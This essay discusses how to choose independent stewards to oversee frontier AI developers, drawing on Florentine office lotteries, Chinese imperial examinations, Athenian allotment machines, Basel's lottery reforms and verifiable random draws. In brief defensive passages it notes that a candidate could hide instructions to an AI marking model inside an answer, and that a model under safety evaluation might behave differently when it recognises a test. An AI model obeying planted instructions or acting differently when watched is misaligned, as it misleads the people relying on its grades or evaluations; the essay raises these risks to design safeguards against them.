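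Repeated surnames reveal a group's hold on office better in Venice than in Florence, where the Medici spread offices among many families and no surname became dominant. Sorting the winners by faction revealed the Medici's influence. For AI experts, the equivalent of a surname is a shared employer, funder, research group or former boss. If half the people on a list have worked for the same company or depend on grants from the same foundation, it doesn't much matter that they come from twenty countries.

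The third sign is repeated use of an emergency power over the list. *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination* (2023) attributes decades of Medici control to the balìa and the family's grip on the electoral lists. The accoppiatori chose by hand only in some years, so each return to the practice could look like a response to the latest danger. A modern version might be a rule that lets sitting trustees fill a vacancy from their own shortlist on the grounds that there is no time for the normal process. Using such a rule once could be reasonable, but after the third time someone should ask why the normal process is never ready.

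Delays in renewing the list of eligible people deserve the same suspicion. Florentine governments postponed new scrutinies, the votes that decided who was eligible for office, when the names already in the bags suited them. A fixed renewal date that sitting members can't change prevents this.

### How many people could oversee frontier AI

Most of the people who know frontier AI best work for its developers, used to work for them, or depend on money from them. Many own shares or options. Others work for the developers' investors, or for the cloud and chip companies that supply the developers. Universities and research institutes are less directly involved, but many take grants, computing credits or donations from the same companies and from people who grew rich through them.

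This rough calculation of how much remains starts with the 2,600 people who applied to join the UN's scientific panel on AI, since they at least wanted a job of this kind. The percentages are guesses, and each applies to the people left after the previous row.

| Requirement | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied to the UN panel | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Knows frontier AI well enough (10%, 25%, 40%) | 260 | 650 | 1,040 |
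| Doesn't work for a developer, major investor or supplier (30%, 50%, 70%) | 78 | 325 | 728 |
| Doesn't depend on their funding (40%, 60%, 80%) | 31 | 195 | 582 |
| Has no significant shares, or would sell them (70%, 80%, 90%) | 22 | 156 | 524 |
| Would accept limits on later jobs (30%, 50%, 70%) | 7 | 78 | 367 |

The range is very wide, and the starting number is also debatable because some excellent candidates would never apply and would have to be asked. Still, the pool is unlikely to number in the thousands. A pool of 78 is also small enough for a company to know everyone in it. The company could win the goodwill of a third of them with 26 fellowships or research grants, a trivial expense for a business of this size, without needing to know who would eventually be chosen.

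The easiest way to enlarge the pool is to stop requiring the same expertise for every seat. Anthropic's trust already includes an economist and a physicist. A body of nine might need three people who can follow a technical argument about an AI system. The others could come from law, auditing, medicine or public administration, where far more people have no connection to the industry. Drawing names from a separate bag for each group, as Florence did with guilds and districts, could guarantee the mixture.

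But the six would rely on the three for technical questions, so anyone trying to influence the body would concentrate on the technical list, much as Florence's rulers did with the little bag. That list needs the strictest supervision and is also the hardest to fill.

### Conflict-of-interest rules for entering the pool

The basic rule should bar anyone who works or consults for a frontier developer, or for one of its large investors or major suppliers, or who has done so in the past two or three years. It has to cover all the developers, because a shareholder or former executive of one may want to use the seat to hold back a competitor. A longer ban would be safer in some ways but would exclude many of the people who know how these companies work, including those who left because they objected to something.

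Shares and options need a separate rule, since people can keep them for decades after leaving the job. A person should have to sell them, and any held by a spouse or dependent children, before taking office. A small holding through a broad index fund is probably harmless, and banning it would exclude almost everyone with a pension.

Funding is the most awkward case. If a rule barred everyone whose institution had accepted money from a developer, a company could disqualify a hostile professor by donating to the university, much as a Florentine official could disqualify an enemy by discovering a tax debt. A better test is whether the candidate controls the money or would lose a job or a research group without it. Applying it takes some judgement, so a body independent of both the company and the sitting stewards should do so, give written reasons and hear appeals.

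Florence's bar on relatives suggests a similar limit on people who share an employer or a main funder, since they may each be acceptable alone but a problem together. The UN panel's limit of two members per employer would be too loose for a body of nine. A limit of one would be better, and it should also apply to main funders.

Most of these checks should happen at the moment of selection. Florence let ineligible men keep their tickets and checked their eligibility when their names were drawn. Candidates for an AI body could likewise enter the pool while they still held shares or a consulting contract, if they promised in writing to give these up when chosen. Checking at selection would keep more people in the pool and catch anyone who took a job with a developer after joining it. The waiting period should still apply to current employees, because someone who expects to return to the company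 would remain a risk after resigning.

### Who should propose the names

A company that leads its own search, as Anthropic did for its first trustees, knows what the work involves, has the resources to search carefully, and can persuade busy people who would never fill in an application form. But it will also tend to find people it already knows and likes, and even a sincere search committee is unlikely to look hard for the person who would cause it the most trouble.

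An open call, such as California makes for the commission that draws its electoral districts, lets in people no insider would have thought of. Somebody still has to cut thousands of applications down to a usable list, as the Secretary-General's staff did at the UN, so an open call doesn't settle who controls the pool. It also attracts people who badly want the position, and an organised group can flood it by telling its members to apply.

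Outside institutions could nominate instead, as Florence's guilds and neighbourhoods did. Scientific academies, professional associations, consumer groups and national auditors might each put forward a few names. A company would then have to influence many organisations to control the list. But by the later fourteenth century the guilds had come to represent political coalitions more than distinct trades, and a scientific academy could change in a similar way if developers paid for enough of its work. No institution should therefore supply more than a small share of the list, and the right to nominate should be reviewed every few years.

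Nomination by outside institutions is the best main way to find candidates for a frontier AI body, with an open call to reach people those institutions have overlooked. The company could describe the work and correct factual errors about candidates, but it should not propose names or see the list before it is final. The people who screen the list should be ineligible for seats filled from it. Florence adopted a version of that rule in 1495, when it suspended selection by lot and had a new great council choose officeholders through electors who could not hold office themselves.

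The new names should also join the old ones instead of replacing them. Mixing the bags ruined the Albizzi, but it was a useful safeguard for the public because rigging one scrutiny was not enough to control the result. Suppose a pool consists of five yearly groups of equal size, and 20% of its members lean towards the company. If a faction captures the screening and raises that share to 80% in each new group, the share across the whole pool rises to 32% after one year and 44% after two. It reaches a majority only in the third year, by which time anyone who compares the groups should be able to see the pattern.

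## Testing candidates without favour

Whoever screens candidates for merit can also use the chance to favour a friend. A written examination is meant to prevent this by hiding everything from the judge except the answers. China's imperial examinations, which ran from 605 to 1905 with some interruptions, developed this idea thoroughly. At most stages of the later system, the examiners saw neither a candidate's name nor his handwriting.

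Around 1500, about 1.5 million men sat the local tests every two years, according to *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* (Elman, 2014). Some 75,000 went on to the provincial examinations, and 6,000 of those to the capital. Even the lowest degree brought exemption from taxes and corporal punishment. The highest was close to a requirement for power. Over 90% of the 4,200 key officials of the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) held it, according to a draft of *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2015).

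### Hiding the candidate from the examiner

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), officials checked the careers and criminal records of each candidate and his family before the exam, according to the South China Morning Post's *Exams even tougher in old days*. A man with a convicted relative, or one who worked as an actor, could get round this by moving to another province and changing his name. Later dynasties made candidates find local scholars to vouch for them, which also made it harder to send a hired substitute.

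Guards searched candidates for hidden notes at the gate. After one such search, a student from Hunan named Wang Jin complained that he had been framed. Academia Sinica's *False Accusation of Dismissed Student Wang Jin at an Examination Official* records that investigators concluded he had smuggled notes in, and that the government banished him to a remote military post when he took his case to Beijing. After the search, candidates wrote in a locked and heavily policed compound, where they could not easily confer or get outside help. The examiners were shut in too, so that nobody could bribe them.

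Covering candidates' names was meant to stop examiners from favouring people they knew. Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China* explains that the Song government did this largely to reassure the candidates, who cared more about fairness than the early emperors did. But examiners could still recognise a pupil's handwriting, so clerks copied out every script and the examiners marked the copy.

Copying gave the clerks a chance to improve or spoil an answer, so someone had to compare the copies with the originals. A review of provincial papers from 1855 found red-ink copies with text missing and black-ink originals with more corrections than the rules allowed. The examination officials lost between three and twelve months' pay, and the successful candidates had to miss the next examination in the capital, according to Academia Sinica's *Communication from Ministry of Personnel on the Administered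 Punishments of Officials*. Papers from the final stage, over which the emperor presided, were not copied. Wang (2025), in *Whispers from the hall of secrets*, describes a surviving paper from 1778 in the candidate's own hand.

None of this helped if the examiner had taken a bribe. In the Song palace examination, two examiners therefore graded each script, the second without seeing the first's grade, and a third official settled any disagreement. Relatives of the examiners sat a separate test under other examiners, because an examiner might recognise a relative's essay even in someone else's handwriting. Under the Qing, the sons of central government officials had to take the examination in their fathers' home prefectures, away from their fathers' colleagues.

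Regional quotas originated in a fraud accusation that investigators could not confirm. In 1397 all 51 successful candidates came from the south, and northerners accused the examiners of favouritism or bribery. *Famous Cheating Scandals from Chinese History* (Sun, 2021) recounts that a team of twelve officials reread the papers and found that the southerners had done better. The emperor punished most of the team, executed one of its leading members and published a new list of 61 men, all from the north. In 1425 the government reserved 40% of the highest degrees for northerners, and a year later it changed the split to 55% for the south, 35% for the north and 10% for a central region.

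Quotas mean passing over some people with higher marks, but this may have done less harm than one would expect. *The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Affirmative Action* (Xue and Zhang, 2025) studies a 1712 reform that tried to equalise acceptance rates across provinces. More candidates from the weaker provinces won posts afterwards, and their performance did not suffer.

### How candidates and examiners cheated

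Covering names and copying scripts did not stop a candidate from putting a signal in the text. In 1893 Zhou Jiefu, a former member of the elite Hanlin Academy, wanted his son to pass the next examination and knew the chief examiner. According to Sun, he and five other families sent the examiner money and a note listing four characters that their sons would work into their essays. An honest clerk would have copied the signal with the rest of the text. The plan failed only because the examiner, who was wary of incriminating letters, had a colleague open the envelope, and Zhou spent eight years in prison.

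Other cheats tried to learn the questions in advance. In 1499 only the painter Tang Yin and a friend could answer one of the essay questions, and both had visited an examiner beforehand. The government barred them from future examinations, although the only evidence was a confession under torture that the examiner had mentioned something relevant. Many historians doubt that the two men cheated.

Bribery of examiners led to the harshest punishments. After the Jiangnan provincial examination of 1657, plays mocking the examiners began to circulate, and the emperor made all 112 successful candidates sit the test again. Fourteen failed, and another eight failed a further test the next year. The justice ministry proposed executing two of the nineteen examination officials, but the emperor ordered all nineteen executed, according to Academia Sinica's *Administrative Punishments for the Case of Malpractice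 in the Jiangnan Provincial Examination*. Retesting is a clever check, though some of the 22 who failed may have been honest men who performed badly on the day.

Jiangnan had another scandal in 1711, when sons of rich merchants did suspiciously well and angry students paraded a statue of the god of wealth. The provincial governor, Zhang Boxing, accused his superior, Gali, of sharing in the bribes, and Gali accused him of other offences in return. The Kangxi emperor dismissed Gali and kept Zhang, and the court condemned the deputy chief examiner and two of his colleagues to death. The case took more than a year, partly because the officials sent to investigate were reluctant to find against someone as powerful as Gali.

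In 1858 the corruption reached one of the empire's most senior officials, Bojun, the president of the revenue ministry, who was in charge of the examination in Shuntian, the prefecture around Beijing. The government executed him in March 1859, making him the highest official to die over an examination scandal under the Qing. An 1864 magazine article, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, describes what appears to be the same affair, in which someone slipped the head examiner an essay that the candidate hadn't written. Some later writers claimed that Bojun was the victim of a conspiracy. Gabbiani (2016), in *Corruption and its Enemies*, went through the investigation records and found politics and corruption closely entangled in the case. A rule that carries the death penalty also gives officials an easy way to remove a rival.

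Executions did not end the cheating, although nobody knows how much more there would have been without them. An odd pattern among the winners usually exposed it, such as a cluster of rich families or the only two men who could answer an impossibly hard question. But the emperor also saw a suspicious pattern in 1397, and his own investigators told him it was innocent. Such a pattern therefore justifies opening an inquiry, but it is a poor basis for convicting anyone.

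The state also sold lower degrees to raise money, which Bai and Jia note became a larger problem in the dynasty's last decades. One buyer, Zhang Guangsi, bought the rank of prefect as a student in the early eighteenth century and rose to govern several provinces. Officials also sold degrees for their own profit, and in 1781 the emperor executed 56 of them in Gansu for it. Blind marking doesn't protect against corruption when people can buy the qualification without sitting the test.

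### What the examinations selected for

Even an honest examination favoured families with money, because preparing for it took years in which a young man earned little. Bai and Jia cite an estimate from one region that a family of five needed about 1.5 acres of land to support one candidate for the entry-level test. About 30 to 40% of households in the late Qing owned that much. Clans sometimes pooled money for a promising boy from a poor family.

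Elman thinks the system opened the elite to outsiders much less than this suggests. Rich lineages funded their own schools and used wealth from land and trade to prepare candidates for degrees. Peasants, traders and artisans made up 90% of the population but were not among the highest graduates, and women could not take the exams. Offices went mostly to families who could already afford a classical education.

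The syllabus consisted mainly of Confucian texts, which candidates memorised and then discussed in "eight-legged" essays, named for their eight set parts. A fixed form makes marking faster and leaves less room for a marker's whims. It also rewards people who have absorbed the approved way of thinking, which suited a court that wanted loyal officials. By 1905 critics complained that the examinations picked obedient men who knew nothing of science or engineering. Elman warns against overstating how efficiently the system did this. Tired examiners could not read every essay carefully, and the final rankings were "very haphazard".

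The government abruptly abolished the examinations in September 1905. Bai and Jia (2016) used the abolition to test whether an open route into the elite had helped keep the peace. Each of 262 prefectures had a quota of men who could pass the entry-level examination, and the quotas had changed only once since 1724. Men in some prefectures therefore had much better odds of passing than men in others, and more to lose when the route closed. Bai and Jia traced the home prefectures of 1,277 members of revolutionary groups from 1900 to 1906 and compared prefectures with high and low quotas per person before and after the abolition.

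In the 2015 draft, prefectures with a quota per person one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale) were 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce revolutionaries after the abolition, an increase equal to about half the average probability. They were also about five points more likely to have an early uprising in the 1911 revolution, which brought down the dynasty. Prefectures with high quotas were richer and more important, so they might have been restless anyway, but quotas did not predict where the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901 took place. Bai and Jia think the most likely explanation is that ambitious commoners had lost their hope of rising. *The Making of Bad Gentry* adds that the abolition worsened the conduct of local elites and contributed to protests against them.

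So an examination can win support from people who will probably never pass it. I don't expect a test for AI stewards to win much support this way, because people can't realistically hope for a career on a body with nine seats.

### What civil service reform changed

Britain and the United States adopted examinations much later, and their records let researchers measure the effects. In Britain, the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854 led to competitive examinations for the home civil service, and an order of 1870 extended them. Brufal (2025) hypothesises in *Resisting Reform* that powerful departments could keep their old hiring habits after 1870, while weaker ones had to comply.

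For decades after the change, until 1930, the minister in charge of Britain's colonies still appointed their governors as he liked. Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, studied how this affected the governors' work, using data on 456 governors and 70 colonies. Ministers changed every three years or so, while governors served for six, so the same governor in the same colony might answer first to a stranger and then to a relative or a man from his old school.

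Governors with a connection to the minister earned 10% more, because they got the better colonies. *The costs of public sector patronage*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of Xu's research, reports that they also raised 4% less revenue a year than the same men did without a connection, mainly because they granted more tax exemptions. Both gaps disappeared after 1930. Much else changed in the empire after that date, but a gap that exists only while the minister controls appointments is what favouritism would produce. The 1930 reform put appointments under an independent board, as Xu's 2017 draft explains, rather than introducing an examination. For jobs as senior as a steward's, the best evidence here therefore supports taking the choice away from the patron, but does not settle whether a test is the way to do it.

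In the United States, winning parties used to hand out government jobs to their supporters. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced examinations for some of these jobs, two years after a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield. The act at first covered only 14,000 of 133,000 federal employees, according to Government Executive (2022).

In *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, Moreira and Pérez (2024) studied the customs service, where the law applied only to districts with at least 50 employees. They compared these with smaller districts before and after 1883. In an earlier version, they report that new employees in jobs with an examination were 9 percentage points more likely to have come from a profession, and that turnover over two years fell by 27%. Yet the districts collected no more revenue per dollar spent. The law exempted the lowest-paid jobs, and the share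 of workers in such jobs nearly doubled. It also exempted the collectors who ran the districts, who seem to have affected the results.

In *Strengthening State Capacity* (2023), Aneja and Xu found a clearer benefit in the post office. Across 2,319 cities, delivery errors fell by 15 to 20% where the reform applied. The examinations do not seem to have caused this, since the reform did not significantly change the kind of people the post office hired. But clerks and carriers no longer lost their jobs whenever the presidency changed hands, and the improvement was largest in election years. Xu told the American Economic Association, in *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), that the researchers had at first expected better selection to explain the improvement.

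The two American studies conflict less than they seem to. The reform covered only eleven customs districts, so the customs estimate is imprecise, and Aneja and Xu point out that their own result falls within that estimate's range of uncertainty. For an AI oversight body, the customs service is the more worrying example. A company that had to accept examined stewards could shift the real work to unexamined advisers or an unexamined secretariat, so the test would have to cover senior staff too.

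### What a test for AI stewards could cover

A steward with a technical seat should be able to read a safety evaluation and see what it does not establish. Examiners might describe a model that failed all 200 attempts at a dangerous task, and ask what a board could conclude. A good candidate would ask whether the testers gave the model the tools and time a determined criminal would have, and whether it might have behaved differently because it could tell it was being tested. The candidate should also know that 200 failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, which could mean 15,000 successes in a million attempts.

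In another question, the setters could remove an entire category of risk, such as theft of the model itself, from a release plan and ask candidates what is missing. This is harder to cram for than a question about known risks, and closer to the job. Markers would need to give credit for sensible answers that the setters hadn't thought of. Candidates for non-technical seats could take a shorter paper on weighing evidence and spotting conflicts of interest.

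Neither the developer nor the sitting stewards should set the test, because either could write one that only people like themselves would pass. A panel might instead combine researchers from government AI institutes and universities with people who investigate accidents in aviation or medicine. It should include critics of the developers' whole approach to safety, and markers should grade the reasoning more than the conclusion. Otherwise the test would become a modern eight-legged essay, in which candidates recite a company's own safety framework. The panel could write far more questions than it needed and choose among them at random on the morning of the test, so that leaked questions would be less useful.

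Blind marking is difficult in a field this small. If only 78 people qualify, as in the middle estimate of the pool above, a marker may recognise a colleague from a favourite argument. Short typed answers and a ban on citing one's own work would help. Each marker could also grade only one question across all the scripts, so that nobody reads enough of one candidate's work to guess who wrote it. Two people should grade every answer independently, with a third to settle large differences. Markers would have to declare former students, co-authors and colleagues, whose scripts would go to someone else.

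The organisers could check the markers by secretly giving them the same answer twice under different numbers. If the two grades were far apart, the marking would be too inconsistent to rely on, whether or not anyone was corrupt.

Eminent people may refuse to take part. A former chairman of the Federal Reserve, for example, would probably not agree to have his pockets searched before a test. Keeping the test to half a day and never publishing the names of those who failed would reduce the embarrassment, but some good candidates would still stay away, which is a reason to keep the test basic.

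### Cheating and marking with AI models

A test that candidates take at home now measures mostly which AI model they used. The organisers would need to hold the test in a supervised room, on their own computers, with no outside connection. If a setter tried out a draft question on a developer's chatbot, the question would pass through the computers of a company with an interest in the result. Running a model on the panel's own machines avoids this.

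AI models make coaching cheap, which should weaken the advantage that rich lineages had in China. Anyone can now practise on invented safety reports and get detailed criticism within seconds. A developer could still give its favourites better preparation, such as experience with internal evaluations that outsiders never see.

Stewards will use AI at work, so part of the test should allow it. Candidates could receive a long evaluation report and a model's summary of it that leaves out an important failure. Those who relied on the summary would miss the failure.

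A model could do the work of the Chinese copying clerks by rewriting every answer in the same plain style, which would hide the author much better than typing does. It might also correct a mistake or drop a qualification, so candidates should approve the rewrite before anyone marks it. Rewriting would remove many agreed code words. A model could also search the originals for unusual phrases that appear in several scripts, which no examiner in 1893 could have done across thousands of essays.

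Human markers should still decide the grades. With a hundred or so scripts, there is little need to save their time. If a model did the marking, a candidate might hide instructions to it in an answer, much as Zhou's son would have hidden his four characters, and the model might give higher marks to writing that resembles its own. A developer's model also should not grade the people who will oversee that developer. A model from elsewhere could be an extra reader. If its grade differed from the human markers' grade, people would reread the script, but the model's grade alone would never change the result.

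### Why a pass mark is safer than a ranking

No test of this kind can measure integrity. A dishonest candidate knows that a steward should refuse a bribe, and will write a good answer saying so. Chinese candidates spent years studying moral philosophy, and Zhou had excelled in the examinations before he tried to corrupt one. Questions about ethics can show whether someone recognises a conflict of interest, but a high score should not count as evidence of how that person will behave when a great deal of money is at stake.

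This is one reason to use the test only to exclude people who could not do the job. China's fixed quotas turned its examinations into a ranking, in which a few extra marks could decide the course of a man's life. The same would happen if the highest scorers became stewards. Small differences in marks are mostly noise, but a company could gain a great deal by slightly raising its favourites' scores.

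Suppose 100 people compete for nine seats, and a developer has coached 20 of them well enough to raise their marks by one standard deviation. If marks follow a bell curve and the top nine win, about five of the nine will be the developer's candidates, a majority. Now suppose everyone above a modest pass mark enters a lottery for the seats, and 69% of the uncoached candidates pass. About 93% of the coached candidates pass too, but they make up only a quarter of the lottery and can expect two or three seats. Without coaching, they would have expected two.

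A pass mark also lowers the value of a bribe. A candidate who bribes a marker to pass them gets a place among about 74 names, and so a 12% chance of a seat. Under a ranking, the same bribe might secure the seat.

The procedure will sometimes pass over an outstanding candidate for an adequate one. That seems acceptable for a body that mostly has to notice problems and refuse favours, provided the pass mark excludes people who can't follow the evidence. The panel should fix the mark before anyone reads a script, because whoever can move it afterwards can choose which borderline candidates get in.

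## Drawing names by lot and proving the draw was fair

Once a test has excluded unqualified candidates, a lottery can choose among the rest. Because no one votes, candidates have no reason to campaign or promise favours, and the winners owe their seats to no one. A company that tries to bribe candidates before the draw will waste most of its money on people who never serve.

Suppose 78 people qualify, as in the middle estimate earlier, and nine of them will serve. If the company knows the nine names in advance, it needs the support of five of those people for a majority. If the names will come from a fair draw, it needs the support of 39 people in the pool to have an even chance of a majority. With the support of 26, a third of the pool, its chance of a majority is about 13%.

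This protection ends once the drawn names are public. The company then needs to win over only five people again, and it may have years to do so. A draw also doesn't prevent anyone from packing the pool with favored candidates, and it gives up choosing people on merit. Athens ran into all three problems.

### What Athens drew and what it elected

Aristotle, or one of his pupils, described the Athenian system in the *Constitution of the Athenians*, written in the 320s BC. The Council of 500 prepared all the business of the citizens' assembly. Athens chose the council's members by lot, fifty from each of the city's ten tribes. They served for a year, and no one could serve more than twice. The city also chose most routine officials by lot, from market inspectors to the men who ran the prison.

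The Athenians made exceptions to selection by lot where a bad choice could be disastrous. They elected all their military officers, including the ten generals, who could stand for re-election as often as they liked. They also elected the treasurer of the military funds, the superintendent of springs and the master-builders of their warships. They evidently did not think everyone was fit for every office, and a modern body that drew its technical members from an untested pool would be relying on chance more than Athens did.

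Athens used to divide some of the offices it filled by lot among the demes, its local districts. The demes sold them, so the city moved most of these draws to the much larger tribes. Aristotle doesn't explain how the sales worked, but presumably a rich man in a small district could pay the few other candidates to stand aside.

Favouritism is still possible after a fair draw. The members of the Athenian Council were known for a whole year, and the Council once awarded the contract for the robe that the city presented to the goddess Athena. The Athenians decided that it had shown favouritism and had a jury drawn by lot award the contract instead. They also limited what a briber could get from any one councillor. The Council's president, who held the state seal and the keys to the treasuries, served for a single night and day and could never serve again.

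### The allotment machine

Athenian juries usually had about 500 members, but a rich defendant could still bribe the whole jury. Aristotle names Anytus, a general prosecuted for losing the fortress of Pylos around 409 BC, as the first to do it. Historians think that jurors at that time sat in the same court all year, so a briber would have known where to find them. By the 320s, nobody knew which jurors would hear a case until the morning of the trial. The *Constitution of the Athenians* explains several steps of the new procedure as precautions against tampering, though it doesn't say that the Anytus affair caused the change.

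The main device was a stone slab with columns of slots and a tube running down one side. Each tribe had two of these machines, and the draw went as follows:

1. Each juror carried a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his deme and one of ten letters. The letters divided his tribe into ten sections of roughly equal size. When he arrived, he dropped the ticket into the chest for his letter.
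2. An attendant shook the chests, and one of the archons, the city's senior magistrates, drew a ticket from each. Its owner had to put all the tickets from that chest into one column of a machine. A different man did this each time, because a permanent official might have tampered with the result.
3. The archon put black and white dice into the tube, with one white die for every five jurors he needed. Each die that came out decided the fate of one row of five tickets. White meant that all five men served, and black meant that they went home.
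4. Each man chosen drew a counter with a letter that stood for a court. He showed it to the archon, who dropped his ticket into that court's chest, so that nobody could gather friendly jurors in one room.
5. An attendant gave him a staff in the colour of his court. If he went to a different one, the staff would give him away.
6. Officials used another lottery to decide which magistrate presided in which court. Inside, a further draw picked one juror to run the water clock that timed the speeches and four to count the votes.

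If 100 men from a tribe turned up and the courts needed 50 of them, their tickets would fill twenty rows of five across the two machines, and the archon would use ten white dice and ten black. Everyone could see the tickets, the dice and the rows, so a spectator could check the result without understanding probability.

Suppose jurors lean 60 to 40 towards conviction. A defendant who knows which 500 will hear his case can win acquittal by bribing about 84 of them. If the 500 will be drawn by lot from a pool of 2,000, he must bribe about 335 people for an even chance of acquittal, and about three quarters of them won't be drawn. Four times as many people could also report him. In general, a draw multiplies the cost of advance bribery by the size of the pool divided by the number of seats.

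The machine worked because the jurors reached their verdict the same day. An AI steward may serve for years, so a draw at the start of the term gives much weaker protection. A body could copy the Athenians more closely by drawing some of its members on the morning of a sensitive decision. For example, it could draw three of its nine members to hear a complaint about a colleague's conflict of interest. This would be less suitable for judging a release, because the few people who understand the evidence need to take part.

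### Basel adds a lottery to its elections

It is hard to tell how much Athens's lotteries achieved because there is no obvious city to compare it with. Basel, which adopted a lottery, can be compared with Zurich, which discussed one at about the same time and rejected it. *Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development* (Geweke and Rost, 2025) follows the two cities from 1666 to 1794. In both, sitting councillors chose most of the new ones and generally served for life, which was more extreme co-optation than anything at Anthropic or OpenAI. By 1666 one family, the Burckhardts, held three of Basel's four most important positions. In Zurich, the council's scribe claimed in 1713 that a seat cost between 1,000 and 1,500 pounds in bribes.

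Basel's first reform, in 1688, introduced secret votes and excluded a random third of the electors just before each election. Often this only made bribery more expensive, probably because a briber could still guarantee a win by buying more electors. With 60 electors, for example, a briber used to need 31. Under the new rule, 40 would vote and 21 votes would be enough, so someone who bought 41 electors, ten more than before, would be certain of winning even if all 20 of the excluded electors were his.

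The reform of 1718 was harder to manipulate. It excluded at least half the electors and divided the rest at random into three groups, each of which chose one candidate. A lottery then decided among the three, so a man who had bought his way onto the shortlist had one chance in three of getting the office. From 1740 there were six groups and six candidates, which cut his chance to one in six.

After 1718, seats on Basel's secret council, the thirteen men who really governed, became more evenly spread among families than in Zurich. The larger council below it changed more slowly. Merchants replaced many of the men who lived off investments and property, and revenue from trade taxes rose. *Qualified lotteries can neutralize conflicts of interest* (Doehne and Rost, 2026) used records of 22,017 male citizens to study entry-level offices. As the citizenry grew, birth or marriage into the right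 family increasingly predicted who got a post, but such ties lost their importance under the lottery.

This is probably the best historical evidence that a shortlist followed by a draw can weaken a closed circle. But it compares only two cities, and conditions in Basel favored adopting the lottery. Basel's clergy supported reform, while Zurich's backed the government, and an earlier revolt had given Basel's great council the power to change the rules. The 1718 law also changed several things at once, so the final draw may not explain the whole effect.

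The lottery did not improve craftsmen's chances of reaching a top position. Some of the merchants' gains came because fewer men pursued government careers once they could no longer count on getting the posts they wanted. A lottery for AI stewards might similarly put off people who badly want power, but it could also put off good candidates who are unwilling to rearrange their lives for a small chance of a seat.

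### Whether a lottery makes leaders humbler

Supporters of lotteries often also argue that someone who wins a hard competition may conclude that he deserves whatever he can take, while someone who knows he was lucky may behave better. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested this in *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020) with 864 students in Zurich, using a procedure modelled on Basel's.

The students worked in groups of six and answered 30 general-knowledge questions under time pressure. In 48 groups, the best scorer became leader. In another 48, a lottery picked the leader from all six members, and in the last 48, a lottery picked from the top three scorers. The leader then divided real money by choosing one of four options. At one extreme, all six people received 210 units. At the other, the leader kept 370 and left each of the others 10.

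Berger and colleagues defined hubris as the abuse of power by overconfident people, so they focused on leaders who had overestimated their own scores. They counted the two greediest options as abuse. The last column of the table covers everyone else and is calculated from their published figures.

| How the group got its leader | Average correct answers by leaders | Overconfident leaders who abused power | Other leaders who abused power |
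|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 15.5 | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Lottery among the top three | 12.1 | 3 of 25 (12%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Lottery among all six | 11.8 | 6 of 17 (35%) | 8 of 31 (26%) |

Among overconfident leaders, the combination of test and lottery did much better than the test alone. The result held after controlling for how selfish the leaders had been in an earlier game and how much they liked risk. Greedy leaders also could not easily claim to be following custom, because when the researchers described the competition to other students, only 7% thought that either greedy option was the right way to divide the money.

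But the leaders who were not overconfident showed the opposite pattern. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this reversal and leave it for future research, since it falls outside their definition of hubris. It matters a great deal to an institution, because abuse of power harms people however confident the leader is. Among all leaders, 15 of 48 abused their power after the competition, 13 after the mixed method and 14 after the pure lottery, and differences this small could easily be chance.

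If AI stewards were much more overconfident than students, a lottery might still improve their conduct. But the experiment lasted 45 minutes, and no company was offering the leaders in it a job. It gives little reason to expect a lottery to make stewards more honest on the whole, so the reason to use one is to keep factions and buyers from choosing the winner.

The public may also dislike leaving high office to chance. In *Wie wichtig sind Manager für den Firmenerfolg*, Osterloh and Frey (2022) regret that Swiss voters rejected a proposal to choose federal judges by lottery from a list of qualified candidates. People are more likely to accept a lottery if they can see that everyone in it is competent and that nobody has rigged it.

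### Attacks on the draw

From 1268, lotteries decided several rounds in the election of Venice's doge. At first a member of the Great Council drew the balls from the urn. The Venetians changed this in 1328, presumably because they worried that he might cheat. From then on, the youngest member of the inner council prayed at St Mark's Basilica on the morning of the election, then came out and picked the first boy he saw to draw the balls.

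A child has no faction or career, so he seems a good choice, but Mowbray and Gollmann point out that everyone knew where and when the councillor would come out to choose a boy. A family could have trained a boy to favour its balls and sent him into the square at the right moment, though there is no record that anyone did. Mowbray and Gollmann suggest that several councillors should have picked the place at the last minute, and that members should have been able to object to a boy who seemed biased.

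A draw could also be unfair without any cheating if the balls were poorly mixed. The first two rounds reduced the council to 30 men and then to nine, although one draw could have produced the nine. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect the extra round was there because nobody could properly mix 480 balls in an urn, whereas 30 were manageable.

Computers remove the problem of mixing but make cheating harder to see. Eddie Tipton, who ran information security for an association of American state lotteries, hid code in its number generator that made the results predictable on a few days of the year. He and his associates won prizes in several states before investigators caught him.

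A fair random number generator does not make the draw fair if somebody can manipulate the other steps. An organiser could run the draw in private until a friend wins, then announce only the last result. They could also wait for the random number and then reorder the list so that it selects the person they want, or find a reason to disqualify the winner and draw again. Florence's notary drew more than three names for every seat he filled, so he would have had many opportunities to disqualify people this way.

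The result of one draw almost never reveals any of this. In a fair draw of nine from 78, every possible group of nine is equally likely, including the one a company would have picked. Repeated draws can show a pattern, as the surnames drawn in Florence did, but a trust that fills a few seats a year might need decades to produce enough data, so the proof of fairness has to come from the procedure.

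### How to make a draw that anyone can check

The organisers should first finalise the list of candidates, number the names, and publish a cryptographic commitment, which is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the whole list. Changing a single letter of the list changes the fingerprint, and finding a different list with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The organisers can therefore keep the names private before the draw, but they can't alter them without being detected.

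They then need a random number that nobody controls. They can get one by adding numbers from parties that distrust one another, such as a developer, one of its critics and a government institute. Each party picks a secret number and publishes a fingerprint of it. Once all three fingerprints are public, the parties reveal their numbers, and anyone can check each number against its fingerprint. If the numbers are 51, 20 and 66, the total is 137. Subtracting 78, the number of candidates, leaves 59, so candidate 59 wins.

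If at least one of the three chooses a number at random and keeps it secret, every candidate has the same chance, even if the other two conspire. In practice the numbers have to be very long, because if there were only 78 possibilities, anyone could calculate all 78 fingerprints and see which one matched.

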